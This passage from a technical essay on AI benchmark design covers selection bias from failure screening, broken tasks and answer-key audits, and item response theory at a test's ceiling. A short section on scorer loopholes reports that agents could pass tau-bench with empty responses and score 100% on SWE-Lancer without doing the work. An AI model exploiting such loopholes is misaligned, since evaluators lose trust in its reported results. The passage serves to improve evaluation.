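
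Screening can still allow a fair comparison between two new models if they are about equally similar to the filter models, because both face roughly the same disadvantage. Phang and colleagues did not reject the method, but they recommended testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model's own score to judge how difficult the test is. They also suggested screening with several different models together, so that the penalty does not fall on one model alone. This would cost more, and it would not fix another problem they found: stronger filter models left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Screening also tends to keep tasks with wrong answer keys, since a correct response to such a task is marked as a failure.

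### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to run the filter models again after the selection and publish the new scores as the baseline. In the example with evenly spread chances, this replaces a false 0% with 33%. It takes only computing time, and HLE's organisers did it. The new runs must be independent of the screening runs, which means new random seeds and a temperature above zero. Rerunning corrects the baseline, but the unrelated model still scores 17 points higher.

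Leaving the filter models out of the ranking removes the most direct unfairness, but closely related models may still be at a disadvantage. A new model that shares 80% of its difficulties with the filter model scores 37%, while an equally good but unrelated one scores 50%. Designers also usually screen with the strongest models available, so the ranking loses the models readers most want to compare with their successors.

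Screening tasks with a model that nobody intends to rank avoids this problem. Ovcharov screened with Haiku and kept its results separate from those of the models under study. But such a model is likely to be weak, and the tasks it fails may still be too easy to leave much headroom for a much stronger model, as the results for GPT-5.6 show.

Publishing pass rates on the whole pool of candidates removes the handicap. In the even-spread example, the filter model and its rival both score 50% on the pool, which is their true pass rate. The filter models need no further runs, because they attempted every candidate during the screen. New models need to attempt the kept tasks and only a random sample of the rejected ones, provided the evaluator weights the sample correctly. Suppose the screen keeps 30 of 60 candidates and the evaluator also draws ten of the 30 rejected ones. Each of the ten then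 counts three times. The filter model is expected to pass 33% of the kept tasks and 67% of the rejected ones, which averages to 50%.

Ovcharov's data allow the same calculation on real questions. Each model also answered a sample of 400 kept and 200 rejected items with the question visible. The screen kept 67.8% of the bank, so the last column weights the kept items at 67.8% and the rejected items at 32.2%.

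| Model | Kept items | Rejected items | Whole bank, by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 57.5% | 80.5% | 64.9% |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 58.0% | 73.9% | 63.1% |

Haiku is half a point behind Nova Pro on the kept items but 1.8 points ahead on the whole bank. Both gaps are well within chance error for samples of this size, though the shift is in the direction we would expect if the screening put Haiku at a disadvantage. This is also a mild case of selection by earlier failures, because the screen was based on Haiku's answers with the question hidden, not on its performance on the task itself.

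The whole-pool pass rate is less useful if the pool contains poor tasks. HLE's 70,000 attempts presumably included many poor questions that no expert ever looked at, and a pass rate on those would mean little. A designer who wants a useful figure has to review at least a sample of the rejected tasks to the same standard as the kept ones, so screening saves less expert review.

Designers can instead choose tasks by how difficult people find them, which gives the score a meaning that doesn't depend on any model. Artificial Analysis, for instance, describes GPQA by the scores of people with doctorates in the subject (65%) and of skilled non-experts with web access (34%). If a designer keeps only the questions that a group of people failed, regression to the mean still occurs, but it affects that group's score rather than any one model's.

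Human difficulty, however, is a poor guide to what is hard for models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compared human and model answers on four question sets and found that models did better than people on some questions in one of them, Bamboogle. Other tasks are easy for people but harder for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that are simple for people, chosen so that a failure by a leading model would be surprising. The five best models passed 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when a success required consistent answers over repeated runs and closely related versions of a prompt. A suite chosen by human difficulty may therefore have little headroom unless the designer also makes the scoring stricter. Such a suite is also expensive to build, since people have to attempt every candidate task.

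### Keeping only tasks that some model can pass

Designers sometimes keep a task only if at least one model has passed it, perhaps to show that the task is possible. This reverses the bias and favors the model used for screening. If that model's chances of passing the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it will average 67% on a fresh run of the tasks it passed once, while an equally good model with unrelated strengths will average 50%. The screening model's next score will still tend to be lower than its first.

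*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used this kind of screen. It kept a harmful question only if models from at least two of five families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) refused to answer it, which was the safe response. The paper then checked whether the screen had inflated those families' safety scores. Claude Sonnet 4, which was used in the screen, scored 9.06, lower than Claude Opus 4.1, which was not used and scored 9.36. Gemini and DeepSeek models scored lower on average than three models from outside the five families, and Qwen models scored only 0.10 higher.

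These results make a large bias unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Claude Opus 4.1 may be the safer model, so Claude Sonnet 4 could have had an advantage and still come second. The outside group had only three models, and they may have been unusually cautious. Scoring the same models on a sample of the discarded questions would be a more direct test, because a family that gained from the screen would lose more of its lead on those questions than the others would.

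## Telling hard tasks from broken ones

When a model fails a task, the task may be hard or broken. A *broken task* has a wrong answer key, faulty instructions or faulty scoring, so the scorer can reject a correct response or accept a wrong one. Failure screening doesn't separate hard tasks from broken ones. Even a much better model fails a task with a wrong key, so the screen discards many sound tasks but keeps most of those with a wrong key.

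### How the share of broken tasks grows

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study of image-recognition tests, describes the effect with a short formula:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of candidate tasks that are broken, c is the share of broken candidates that survive screening, and f is the share of all candidates that survive. The result, θ, is the share of surviving tasks that are broken.

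If 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks (5%) are broken and the screen keeps 200 tasks, including all 50 broken ones, the broken share rises to 25%. A suite of 30 tasks drawn from those 200 would contain seven or eight broken ones on average.

The share rises as the screen gets stricter. The next table assumes that 5% of the candidates are impossible to pass and that the filter model's chances of passing the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

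| Failures required | Candidates that survive | Survivors that are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 53% | 10% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 21% | 24% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% |

Using a stronger filter model has the same effect as requiring more failures, because a stronger model solves more of the sound tasks. If it solved all the sound tasks, only broken tasks would remain.

Running the filter model again corrects for its bad luck on sound tasks, but it still scores zero on impossible ones. HLE's filter models scored low the second time, which could therefore mean that the questions were very hard, that many were broken, or both.

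### Wrong labels in ImageNet

Measuring the effect requires a large test whose errors are already known. Guo used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog, which serves as the answer key. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could apply any screen to them and count the wrong labels among the images it kept. The filter models were 103 publicly available classifiers, programs that choose a label for each image.

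The newer relabelling of ImageNet found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Sixty-six classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels all failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of the 1,833 whose status the annotators could decide had a wrong label. The older relabelling gave higher figures, 15.7% overall and 69% among the images that every classifier failed. The two relabellings disagree about 14% of the images, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both found a much higher rate of wrong labels among the images that every classifier failed.

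The formula shows that the rise came from a difference in survival rates. About a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Most of the wrongly labelled images were removed because at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong label as the key. Many of the correctly labelled survivors were ambiguous because they showed several labelled objects. Only 11% of all the survivors were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is the kind of image a designer hopes to find.

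Guo then varied the screens by requiring more classifiers to fail, or one classifier to fail on more croppings of the same image. With either change, each time the share of surviving images halved, the share of wrong labels among them grew by a factor of about 1.4. This relationship also held for two families of classifiers that Guo had not used to fit it, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for each family.

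Its predictions for other screens were less consistent. Guo applied the rules behind three published image tests to ImageNet images and also tried the strictest screen on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs.

| Screen | Wrong labels predicted | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 60.4% | 24.1% |
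| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 46% | 67% |

ImageNet-A's rule limited the classifier to 200 of the 1,000 labels, so fewer images survived, but the screen was no more likely to keep errors. With all 1,000 labels allowed, the prediction came within 4 points. The curve predicted too few wrong labels on ImageNet-V2 and on the strictest screens of CIFAR-10, another image set.

The replays test the screening rules, not the published tests, whose designers also reviewed the images by hand. An annotator who saw no model's answers found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images they could judge. The rate for ImageNet is 11.1%, so the finished test shows no measurable enrichment in wrong labels. But the annotator could not judge 60 of the 200 images, so the true rate could be much higher. After the screen, people had selected clear photographs of single objects, which may have removed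 many errors. Review didn't work as well for ImageNet-Hard. Its designers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images from ImageNet still had no correct label among the accepted answers.

Removing a test's errors doesn't necessarily make it easy. On 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed, Guo's other 36 classifiers scored 22%. They scored 44% on the 444 of those images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object.

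### How far the result carries to text

The formula applies to any screen, but the factor of 1.4 depends on how often models reproduce the errors in the key. Under the single-formula version of the curve, only about 55% of the broken tasks would survive a screen that keeps 20% of all candidates, and the earlier example would end up with about 14% broken tasks instead of 25%. A model that writes its own answer is less likely to match a wrong key by accident than a classifier that picks from a list, so text screens could keep more tasks with wrong keys. But a model may also have learned the same misconception as the question's author, which would lead it to match the wrong key.

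Guo is still preparing a study of purely written tests. The nearest evidence so far comes from VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs with short written answers. Ten people had answered each question, and Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. Answers were disputed for 19% of all questions and 66% of those that six models all failed. The ImageNet curve predicted the shares for 27 screens with an average error of 1.6 percentage points. But a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. In AdVQA, a published set of similar questions that had fooled models, only 10.5% of answers were disputed, possibly because its designers had removed invalid questions.

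After screening purely written questions with stronger models, Phang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about some of them. This disagreement may be a sign of the same effect, but they could not tell whether the disputed questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a multiple-choice test of bioengineering, compared hard and easy questions more directly. Groups of experts reviewed a shuffled list of the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had. They recommended changing or removing 16 of the hardest 20 and five of the easiest 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0012). Most of the flagged questions needed only revision, so this doesn't mean 80% of the hardest ones had a wrong answer key.

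### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE combined a strict screen for questions that AI models failed with a short expert review, so it was likely to contain broken questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked HLE's biology and chemistry questions against published literature. About 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

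The organisers responded with their own checks. Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions, and to about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The subset's figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as doubtful. The gap from FutureHouse's figure is therefore partly due to how a doubtful question is defined.

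In *HLE-Verified*, a larger audit from the technology company Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted all 2,500 questions into 668 that were sound as published, 1,143 that they repaired, and 689 that remained uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, since some had errors only in the worked explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

The repairs raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 11 points on the questions without images, and no model overtook another. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Human experts made the final decisions, but they also saw the answers that leading models gave in repeated attempts, so the corrected answer key could be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

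*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from HLE. Sixteen had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. That count excludes questions with a missing assumption or more than one reasonable reading.

### Regrading six physics tests

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists regrade six tests and found that missing assumptions and faulty scoring mattered a great deal. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields, corrected the scoring, and repaired or removed flawed questions. The table shows average scores over repeated attempts before and after these corrections.

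| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
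| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

The physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent failures to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the scorer and only 19 to the model. The proportions vary between tests. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean evaluation, attributes 342 of 5,808 wrong responses, or about 6%, to defective questions on the three tests it started from.

A scorer can mark a correct answer wrong. One PHYBench question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the scorer compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. A CritPt question about a model of magnetism had no single correct number because it left out a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four.

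The size of the increase has to be interpreted separately for each test. CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison, because the physicists checked every question, kept all but one, and used the same scorer throughout. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26 points. On CritPt, most of the increase came from scoring. With the original wording but the physicists' reference answers and scorer, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they audited.

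The increase on HLE physics came from removing questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score corresponds to about 96 correct answers out of 202, and its corrected score to about 91 out of 116. The corrected score is a fair measure of its ability only if the 86 deleted questions were broken.

### Three impossible tasks in a suite of 30

If three tasks in a suite of 30 are impossible, no model can legitimately score above 90%. A model that solves every sound task passes 27. The Wilson interval for that score, 74% to 97%, excludes the model's true pass rate of 100% on sound tasks. Rerunning the same tasks would give the same 27 passes.

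Impossible tasks can also hide a real difference between strong models. On 30 sound tasks, a perfect model would pass all 30 and a model with a true pass rate of 80% would pass about 24. That six-task lead would be just large enough to be significant on McNemar's test. If three of the 30 tasks were impossible, the perfect model would pass 27 and the weaker one about 22, and a five-task lead would not be significant.

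### Passing without solving the task

A scorer can also be too lenient. In 2025, researchers found that τ-bench's scorer counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, didn't fully separate agents from the material used to score them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any work.

Failure screening removes tasks that the filter model passes through a loophole, but a later model may find a loophole that the filter model missed. Keeping only tasks that some model has passed guards against impossible tasks but tends to retain those with loopholes.

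False passes and false failures can cancel out in the average and still distort comparisons between models. Suppose a suite of 30 tasks has three that are impossible and three that every model passes by using a loophole. Models with true pass rates of 20%, 50% and 80% would then score 26%, 50% and 74%. The middle score is right, but the gaps between the models are a fifth too small. If two models both had a true pass rate of 50% but only one used the loopholes, that model would lead by 5 percentage points.

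Designers can catch the simplest loopholes by submitting an empty response, a random answer and a known wrong solution to each task, all of which should fail. A known correct solution should pass when written in more than one form. Subtler loopholes can be found only by reading the records of successful runs.

### Auditing without favouring a model

Evaluators start an audit with the tasks that their best model failed, because those are the most likely to be broken. But if they check only those tasks, the audit can only help that model. Suppose models D and E each pass 15 of 30 tasks. Both pass the same ten, each passes five that the other fails, and both fail the remaining ten. Suppose also that auditors would object to one task in five, whichever tasks they checked.

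If they check only D's 15 failures, they delete three tasks, on average two that both models failed and one that only E passed. D then scores 15 out of 27 (56%) and E scores 14 out of 27 (52%). If they check all 30 tasks, they delete six, each model loses three passes, and both still score 50%.

This bias may have mildly affected the physics regrading. For HLE physics, the experts reviewed only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Ansari and colleagues used separate runs for the audit and for the published scores, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it. After the deletions, GPT-5.6-Sol had about four fewer correct answers, while Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had seven or eight fewer. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from a quarter of a point to 3 points. A 3-point lead on 116 questions could easily be chance, but we would expect reviewing only the questions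 GPT-5.6-Sol failed to widen its lead.

Guo's corrections to ImageNet-Hard show how much wrongly credited passes can affect a score. Accepting the newly found labels as well as the old ones raised the best classifier's score by 8.0 points. Guo then accepted only labels for objects that were actually in the picture, and scored only the 87% of images that contained a listed object. The classifier gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, and its score rose by only 1.0 point.

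An evaluator with 30 tasks can check every one. On a larger suite, the evaluator can check a random sample of passes and failures from all the models and weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Auditors should not know which model produced a response or how the scorer marked it, and should work out their own answer before seeing the reference answer. The evaluator should also set rules in advance for repairing or deleting tasks, apply every correction to all models, and rerun every model on any task whose wording has changed.

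If models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a reason to check the key but doesn't prove it wrong. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a problem on which 27 of 48 runs, from 16 model configurations, returned the same wrong value. The key was correct, and a majority vote would have replaced it with that value.

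Auditors make mistakes too, and an evaluator can estimate how often by mixing in tasks already known to be sound or broken. In such a check, Guo's annotator rejected no correct labels but accepted four of the 14 wrong ones on which they reached a decision. Guo also used two AI models as judges, counting a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The judges caught 68% of the wrong labels on screened ImageNet images but only one of the 14 that the annotator found in ImageNet-A, so a judge that works well on one kind of task needs to be checked again on another.

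## How a test stops measuring near its top

A suite with no broken tasks can still be too easy for the models it tests. If one model passes 28 of 30 tasks and another passes 29, the second may be slightly better or far better, and the pass rates don't show which. Examiners, who met this problem with gifted pupils decades before AI evaluators did, usually analyse it with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that place test takers' *ability* and tasks' *difficulty* on one scale. The *ceiling* of a test is the region of ability where a test taker passes nearly every task, so the results no longer show how able it is.

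A pass rate depends on the tasks in the suite, since any model scores lower on harder ones. Ability is meant to be independent of the tasks. In *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, a teaching module on theories of testing, Hambleton and Jones explain that a person's expected score changes with the choice of tasks but their ability does not.

### From ability to the chance of passing

Suppose a task asks the test taker to repair a bug in a program. The *one-parameter logistic model*, also called the Rasch model, gives the chance of passing it as

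P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The *two-parameter model* adds the task's *discrimination*, a, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Discrimination is high if the repair depends almost entirely on programming skill, and lower if it also depends on knowing an obscure software library.

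The *three-parameter model* adds a *guessing* parameter, c, which is the chance that even a very weak test taker passes. If the task offered four possible repairs to choose from, c would be about 0.25. The full formula is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model. Setting a to 1 as well gives the one-parameter model. The table shows the chance of passing the repair task if its difficulty is 1.

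| Ability | One parameter | Two parameters (a = 2) | Three parameters (a = 2, c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 88% | 98% | 99% |

All three models assume that a single ability is enough to describe a test taker. They also assume that, once that ability is known, the result on one task does not help predict the result on another.

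### Test information

To estimate ability, the evaluator looks for the value that best explains the results. The *likelihood* of an ability is the chance that a test taker with that ability would produce exactly the observed passes and failures. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the ability at which this chance is highest. A sharp peak means that only a narrow range of abilities fits the results well, and a flat one means that many abilities fit almost equally well. *Test information* measures the sharpness of the peak. For the two-parameter model, it takes four steps to derive:

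1. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the likelihood for one task is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P).
2. The slope of this curve, as ability changes, is a(x − P).
3. The slope falls at a rate of a²P(1 − P), which is the curvature, or the task's information.
4. Results on different tasks are independent at a given ability, so their information adds up.

The test information and the standard error of ability are therefore

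I(θ) = sum over tasks of a²P(1 − P), and standard error = 1/√I(θ)

If P is the chance of passing, P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50% and approaches zero when the result is nearly certain. An evaluator learns very little when a strong model passes an easy task.

The standard error therefore changes with ability. *Test and item information functions in dexter* (dexterities, 2018), a guide to test-analysis software, calls this one of the main differences from classical test theory, which gives everyone in a population the same standard error.

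The next table applies the formula to 30 tasks, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and each run once. The last column gives the standard error of the pass rate in percentage points.

| Ability | Expected passes | Test information | Standard error of ability | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 7.50 | 0.37 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 21.9 | 5.90 | 0.41 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 26.4 | 3.15 | 0.56 | 5.9 |
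| 3 | 28.6 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 2.4 |

As a model's ability rises, the test estimates its pass rate more precisely but its ability less precisely. The expected score rises by about seven tasks between abilities 0 and 1, but by less than one between 3 and 4. A short error bar near 100% can therefore mislead readers into thinking the test has measured a strong model's ability well.

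The test would need about 425 tasks of the current difficulty to bring the standard error at ability 4 down to 0.37, but only 30 tasks of difficulty 4. Running each existing task 14 times would be nearly as good as using 425 tasks, but only if the model's chance of passing each task is exactly what its ability predicts.

Tasks with high discrimination make the ceiling worse, because they separate models sharply near the tasks' difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. If a is 2 instead of 1, the standard error at ability 0 halves to 0.18, but at ability 3 it more than doubles, from 0.86 to 1.84. A designer who doesn't know how strong the next models will be can spread the difficulties instead. With a at 1 and ten tasks each at difficulties 0, 2 and 4, the standard error is 0.52 at ability 0, 0.47 at ability 2 and 0.52 at ability 4. This test is less precise at ability 0 than the 30 equally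 difficult tasks, which gave a standard error of 0.37 there.

### Perfect scores

If a model passes all 30 equally difficult tasks, the likelihood of any ability is P³⁰. This is 2% at ability 2, 58% at ability 4 and 93% at ability 6. It keeps rising towards 100% without reaching a peak, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. This happens even if the tasks differ in difficulty, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely.

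One fix is to use a Bayesian prior for ability, commonly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts about 95% of test takers between −2 and 2. The evaluator multiplies the likelihood by the prior and takes the ability with the highest product. Very high abilities fit a perfect score well but have low prior probability, so the product peaks at a finite ability.

Another repair is the *weighted likelihood* method, which Warm published in 1989. Maximum-likelihood estimates are on average slightly too far from the middle of the scale, and Warm's method removes most of this bias. In the one- and two-parameter models, it multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test information. This information falls towards zero at both ends of the scale, so the estimates stay finite even when all the responses are right or all are wrong, as Partchev notes in *Bias-corrected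 (Warm's) estimates of ability*, the manual page for one implementation.

The manual for another program, Winsteps, defines the estimate in *WMLE = Warm's Weighted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (WLE) = No* as the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score minus a small correction. For equally difficult tasks, the correction is P − ½, where P is the probability of passing each task. Solving for P gives (x + ½)/(n + 1) for x passes in n tasks, which is the same as adding half a pass and half a failure to the results. For 30 passes in 30, P is 30.5/31, and the estimate is ln(30.5/0.5), or 4.11.

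| Method | 20 passes in 30 | 29 passes in 30 | 30 passes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.69 | 3.37 | Infinite |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 0.67 | 2.98 | 4.11 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 0.67 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 0.60 | 2.14 | 2.43 |

With 20 passes, the four estimates lie within 0.1 of one another, much less than their standard error of about 0.4. With 30 passes, the highest possible score, even the finite estimates range from 2.43 to 4.11, although all the methods use the same results. The standard error also depends on the method. It is about 1.45 for Warm's estimate and 0.56 for the narrow prior, so the narrow prior makes the highest score look fairly well measured.

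Specialists in educational testing disagree about how much Warm's correction matters. In *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, Linacre notes that it moves estimates slightly towards the centre, usually by less than their standard error. Linacre's later simulation study, *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction* (2009), found that the correction works across the useful range of a test but that the original bias is too small to matter for most purposes. That conclusion is reasonable for a score of 20 or even 29, but not for a perfect score, where the uncorrected estimate is infinite and the upper limit comes entirely from the correction.

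The 30 passes set a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit. A model of ability 2.25 would pass all 30 tasks about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the ability is at least 2.25. A school board may have good grounds for using a prior to add an upper limit, because it has the results of thousands of earlier pupils from the same population. A prior based on earlier AI models is harder to defend, because developers build each new model to be better than earlier ones.

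Broken tasks can make a test appear to set an upper limit on a model's ability when it doesn't. If three of the 30 tasks are impossible, a perfect model passes 27. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is then 2.20 with a standard error of 0.61, which implies an upper limit of about 3.4. The model passes every sound task, so those 27 results set no upper limit.

### The floor

In the two-parameter model, a test loses precision near the bottom of the scale just as it does near the top. On the 30 equal tasks, the standard error of ability is 0.86 at −3 and 1.37 at −4. A score of zero gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of minus infinity and a Warm estimate of −4.11, and the data support only an upper limit of −2.25. Selecting tasks that the filter models fail puts those models in this region on purpose, so a new hard suite often cannot separate them at first.

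Guessing makes the floor worse than the ceiling. In the three-parameter model, the information from one task is

a² × ((1 − P)/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

If weak models can guess correctly a quarter of the time, the standard error at ability −3 rises from 0.86 to 2.4, while at ability 3 it rises only to 1.0. A weak model that passes a multiple-choice task was probably lucky, so the pass is poor evidence of its ability. Tasks that require a written answer or a working program mostly avoid this problem.

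### Steady progress that looks uneven

The floor and the ceiling both distort how progress looks over time. Suppose a developer releases nine models whose abilities rise from −4 to 4 in steps of one unit. Their expected pass rates on the 30 equal tasks are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A chart of these scores would show a slow start, a steep rise and then a plateau, although ability rose at a constant rate.

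Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) studied this distortion in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* by simulating 200 people who took a test five times. On average, their true scores rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5, and a person's starting level was unrelated to how much they gained. The researchers then set a maximum score of 15, 14 or 13 and lowered any higher score to that maximum. They repeated the simulation 500 times and analysed the results with an ordinary growth model, which fits a trend to each person's scores.

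| Maximum score | People at the maximum on the last test | Estimated average gain (true value 5) | Estimated correlation between start and gain (true value 0) | How often the analysis chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | 0.00 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | −0.24 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | −0.41 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | −0.60 | 0% |

When the maximum score was 13, the analysis underestimated the gain by 17% and always selected a curve over the straight line. It also wrongly suggested that people who started high improved less. Removing everyone who had reached the maximum, or treating their top scores as missing, still gave biased results.

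A *Tobit model* did much better. It treats a maximum score as evidence that the true score is at least that high. At all three maximums, it recovered an average gain of 5.00 and a correlation close to zero. But the model assumes that true scores follow a particular distribution, here a normal one, and the simulation drew them from that same distribution. Wang and colleagues warn that the model can fail when this assumption is wrong.

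They also applied both methods to 608 adults who tried four times to memorise the same 12 words. On the last attempt, 44% of those aged 19 to 39 recalled all 12, compared with 16% of those aged 60 and over. The ordinary model estimated that the youngest group had gained the least, 3.57 words against 3.81 for the oldest. The Tobit model estimated that the youngest group had gained the most, 4.30 words against 3.96. Judging by the published standard errors, neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. But the Tobit model raised the estimated gain by 0.73 words for the youngest group and 0.15 for the oldest, so the ceiling had mostly hidden improvement in the stronger group.

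A test ceiling can also hide improvement in a before-and-after comparison. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* compares two later attempts by 96 of the younger participants. A third of them had a perfect score on the first of these, so their scores could not rise. The average rose from 10.74 to 10.92 words, but the gain was not significant in the usual paired test (p = 0.094).

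Like the tests in these studies, a small AI suite has a fixed maximum score that later test takers reach more often than earlier ones, so an apparent slowdown near 100% is weak evidence that progress has slowed. The problem is worse for AI suites in one respect, because their scores bunch together well before any model passes every task, whereas the simulated scores were accurate until they were cut off at the maximum. The Tobit correction is also poorly suited to AI suites, because it requires many test takers from a population whose distribution is roughly known, and an evaluator may have results from only a dozen models.

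### Harder tests for gifted pupils

Schools can address this more directly by giving able pupils a test meant for older ones. This is called *above-level testing*, and university talent searches in the United States have used it for about 50 years. Pupils aged 12 or 13 who score in the top few percent on their school's usual tests take a college entrance exam such as the SAT, which is designed for 17- and 18-year-olds. The school tests had bunched these pupils' scores together at the top, but according to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), their scores on the entrance exam spread out much as older students' scores do.

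The differences that the harder test reveals are associated with differences in later achievement. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report on more than 2,300 people who had taken the SAT by age 13 and were all in the top 1% for ability. They divided these people into quarters by score and looked at their careers over 25 years later. People in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, secured a patent or published research. This doesn't show that ability alone caused the difference, but the results were similar when the analysis controlled for education level and the university's standing.

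A ceiling can hide a pattern of strengths as well as an overall level. Lubinski and Benbow also describe 563 of these pupils who took spatial ability tests designed for students in the last years of high school. By age 48, 160 of them had published work or secured a patent. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the field of that work, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18%. If the same people had taken the same tests at 17 or 18, nearly all would have scored close to the maximum and looked equally good at everything the tests covered.

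Some pupils in the top 1 in 10,000 reached the limits of even the above-level test, the SAT, before they turned 13.

Item response theory can extract a little more information from an existing test. LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners*, applied it to 1,893 pupils in grades four to six who had taken an above-level test. The method can separate pupils with the same total score based on which questions they got right. In the two-parameter model, for example, a pass on a task with high discrimination counts for more. The method can't separate perfect scores, because everyone with a perfect score passed the same tasks.

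Near-equal scores at the top of a saturated AI suite may hide large and meaningful differences that harder tasks could reveal. Schools can use an existing harder test, whose questions examiners have already tried on many older students to measure their difficulty. *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups* (2016) found that largely the same questions were hard for older students and gifted middle-school pupils. AI evaluators have no stronger group of models on which to measure difficulty first, because the strongest models are the ones they want to test. Talent searches also had thousands of pupils and decades of career records to help confirm that the scores were meaningful.

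### Choosing tasks by their estimated quality

A designer might try to get more from a short test by choosing the tasks with the highest estimated discrimination from a large pool. The estimates for the chosen tasks will tend to be too high, because choosing the highest estimates favors tasks whose discrimination was overestimated (the winner's curse).

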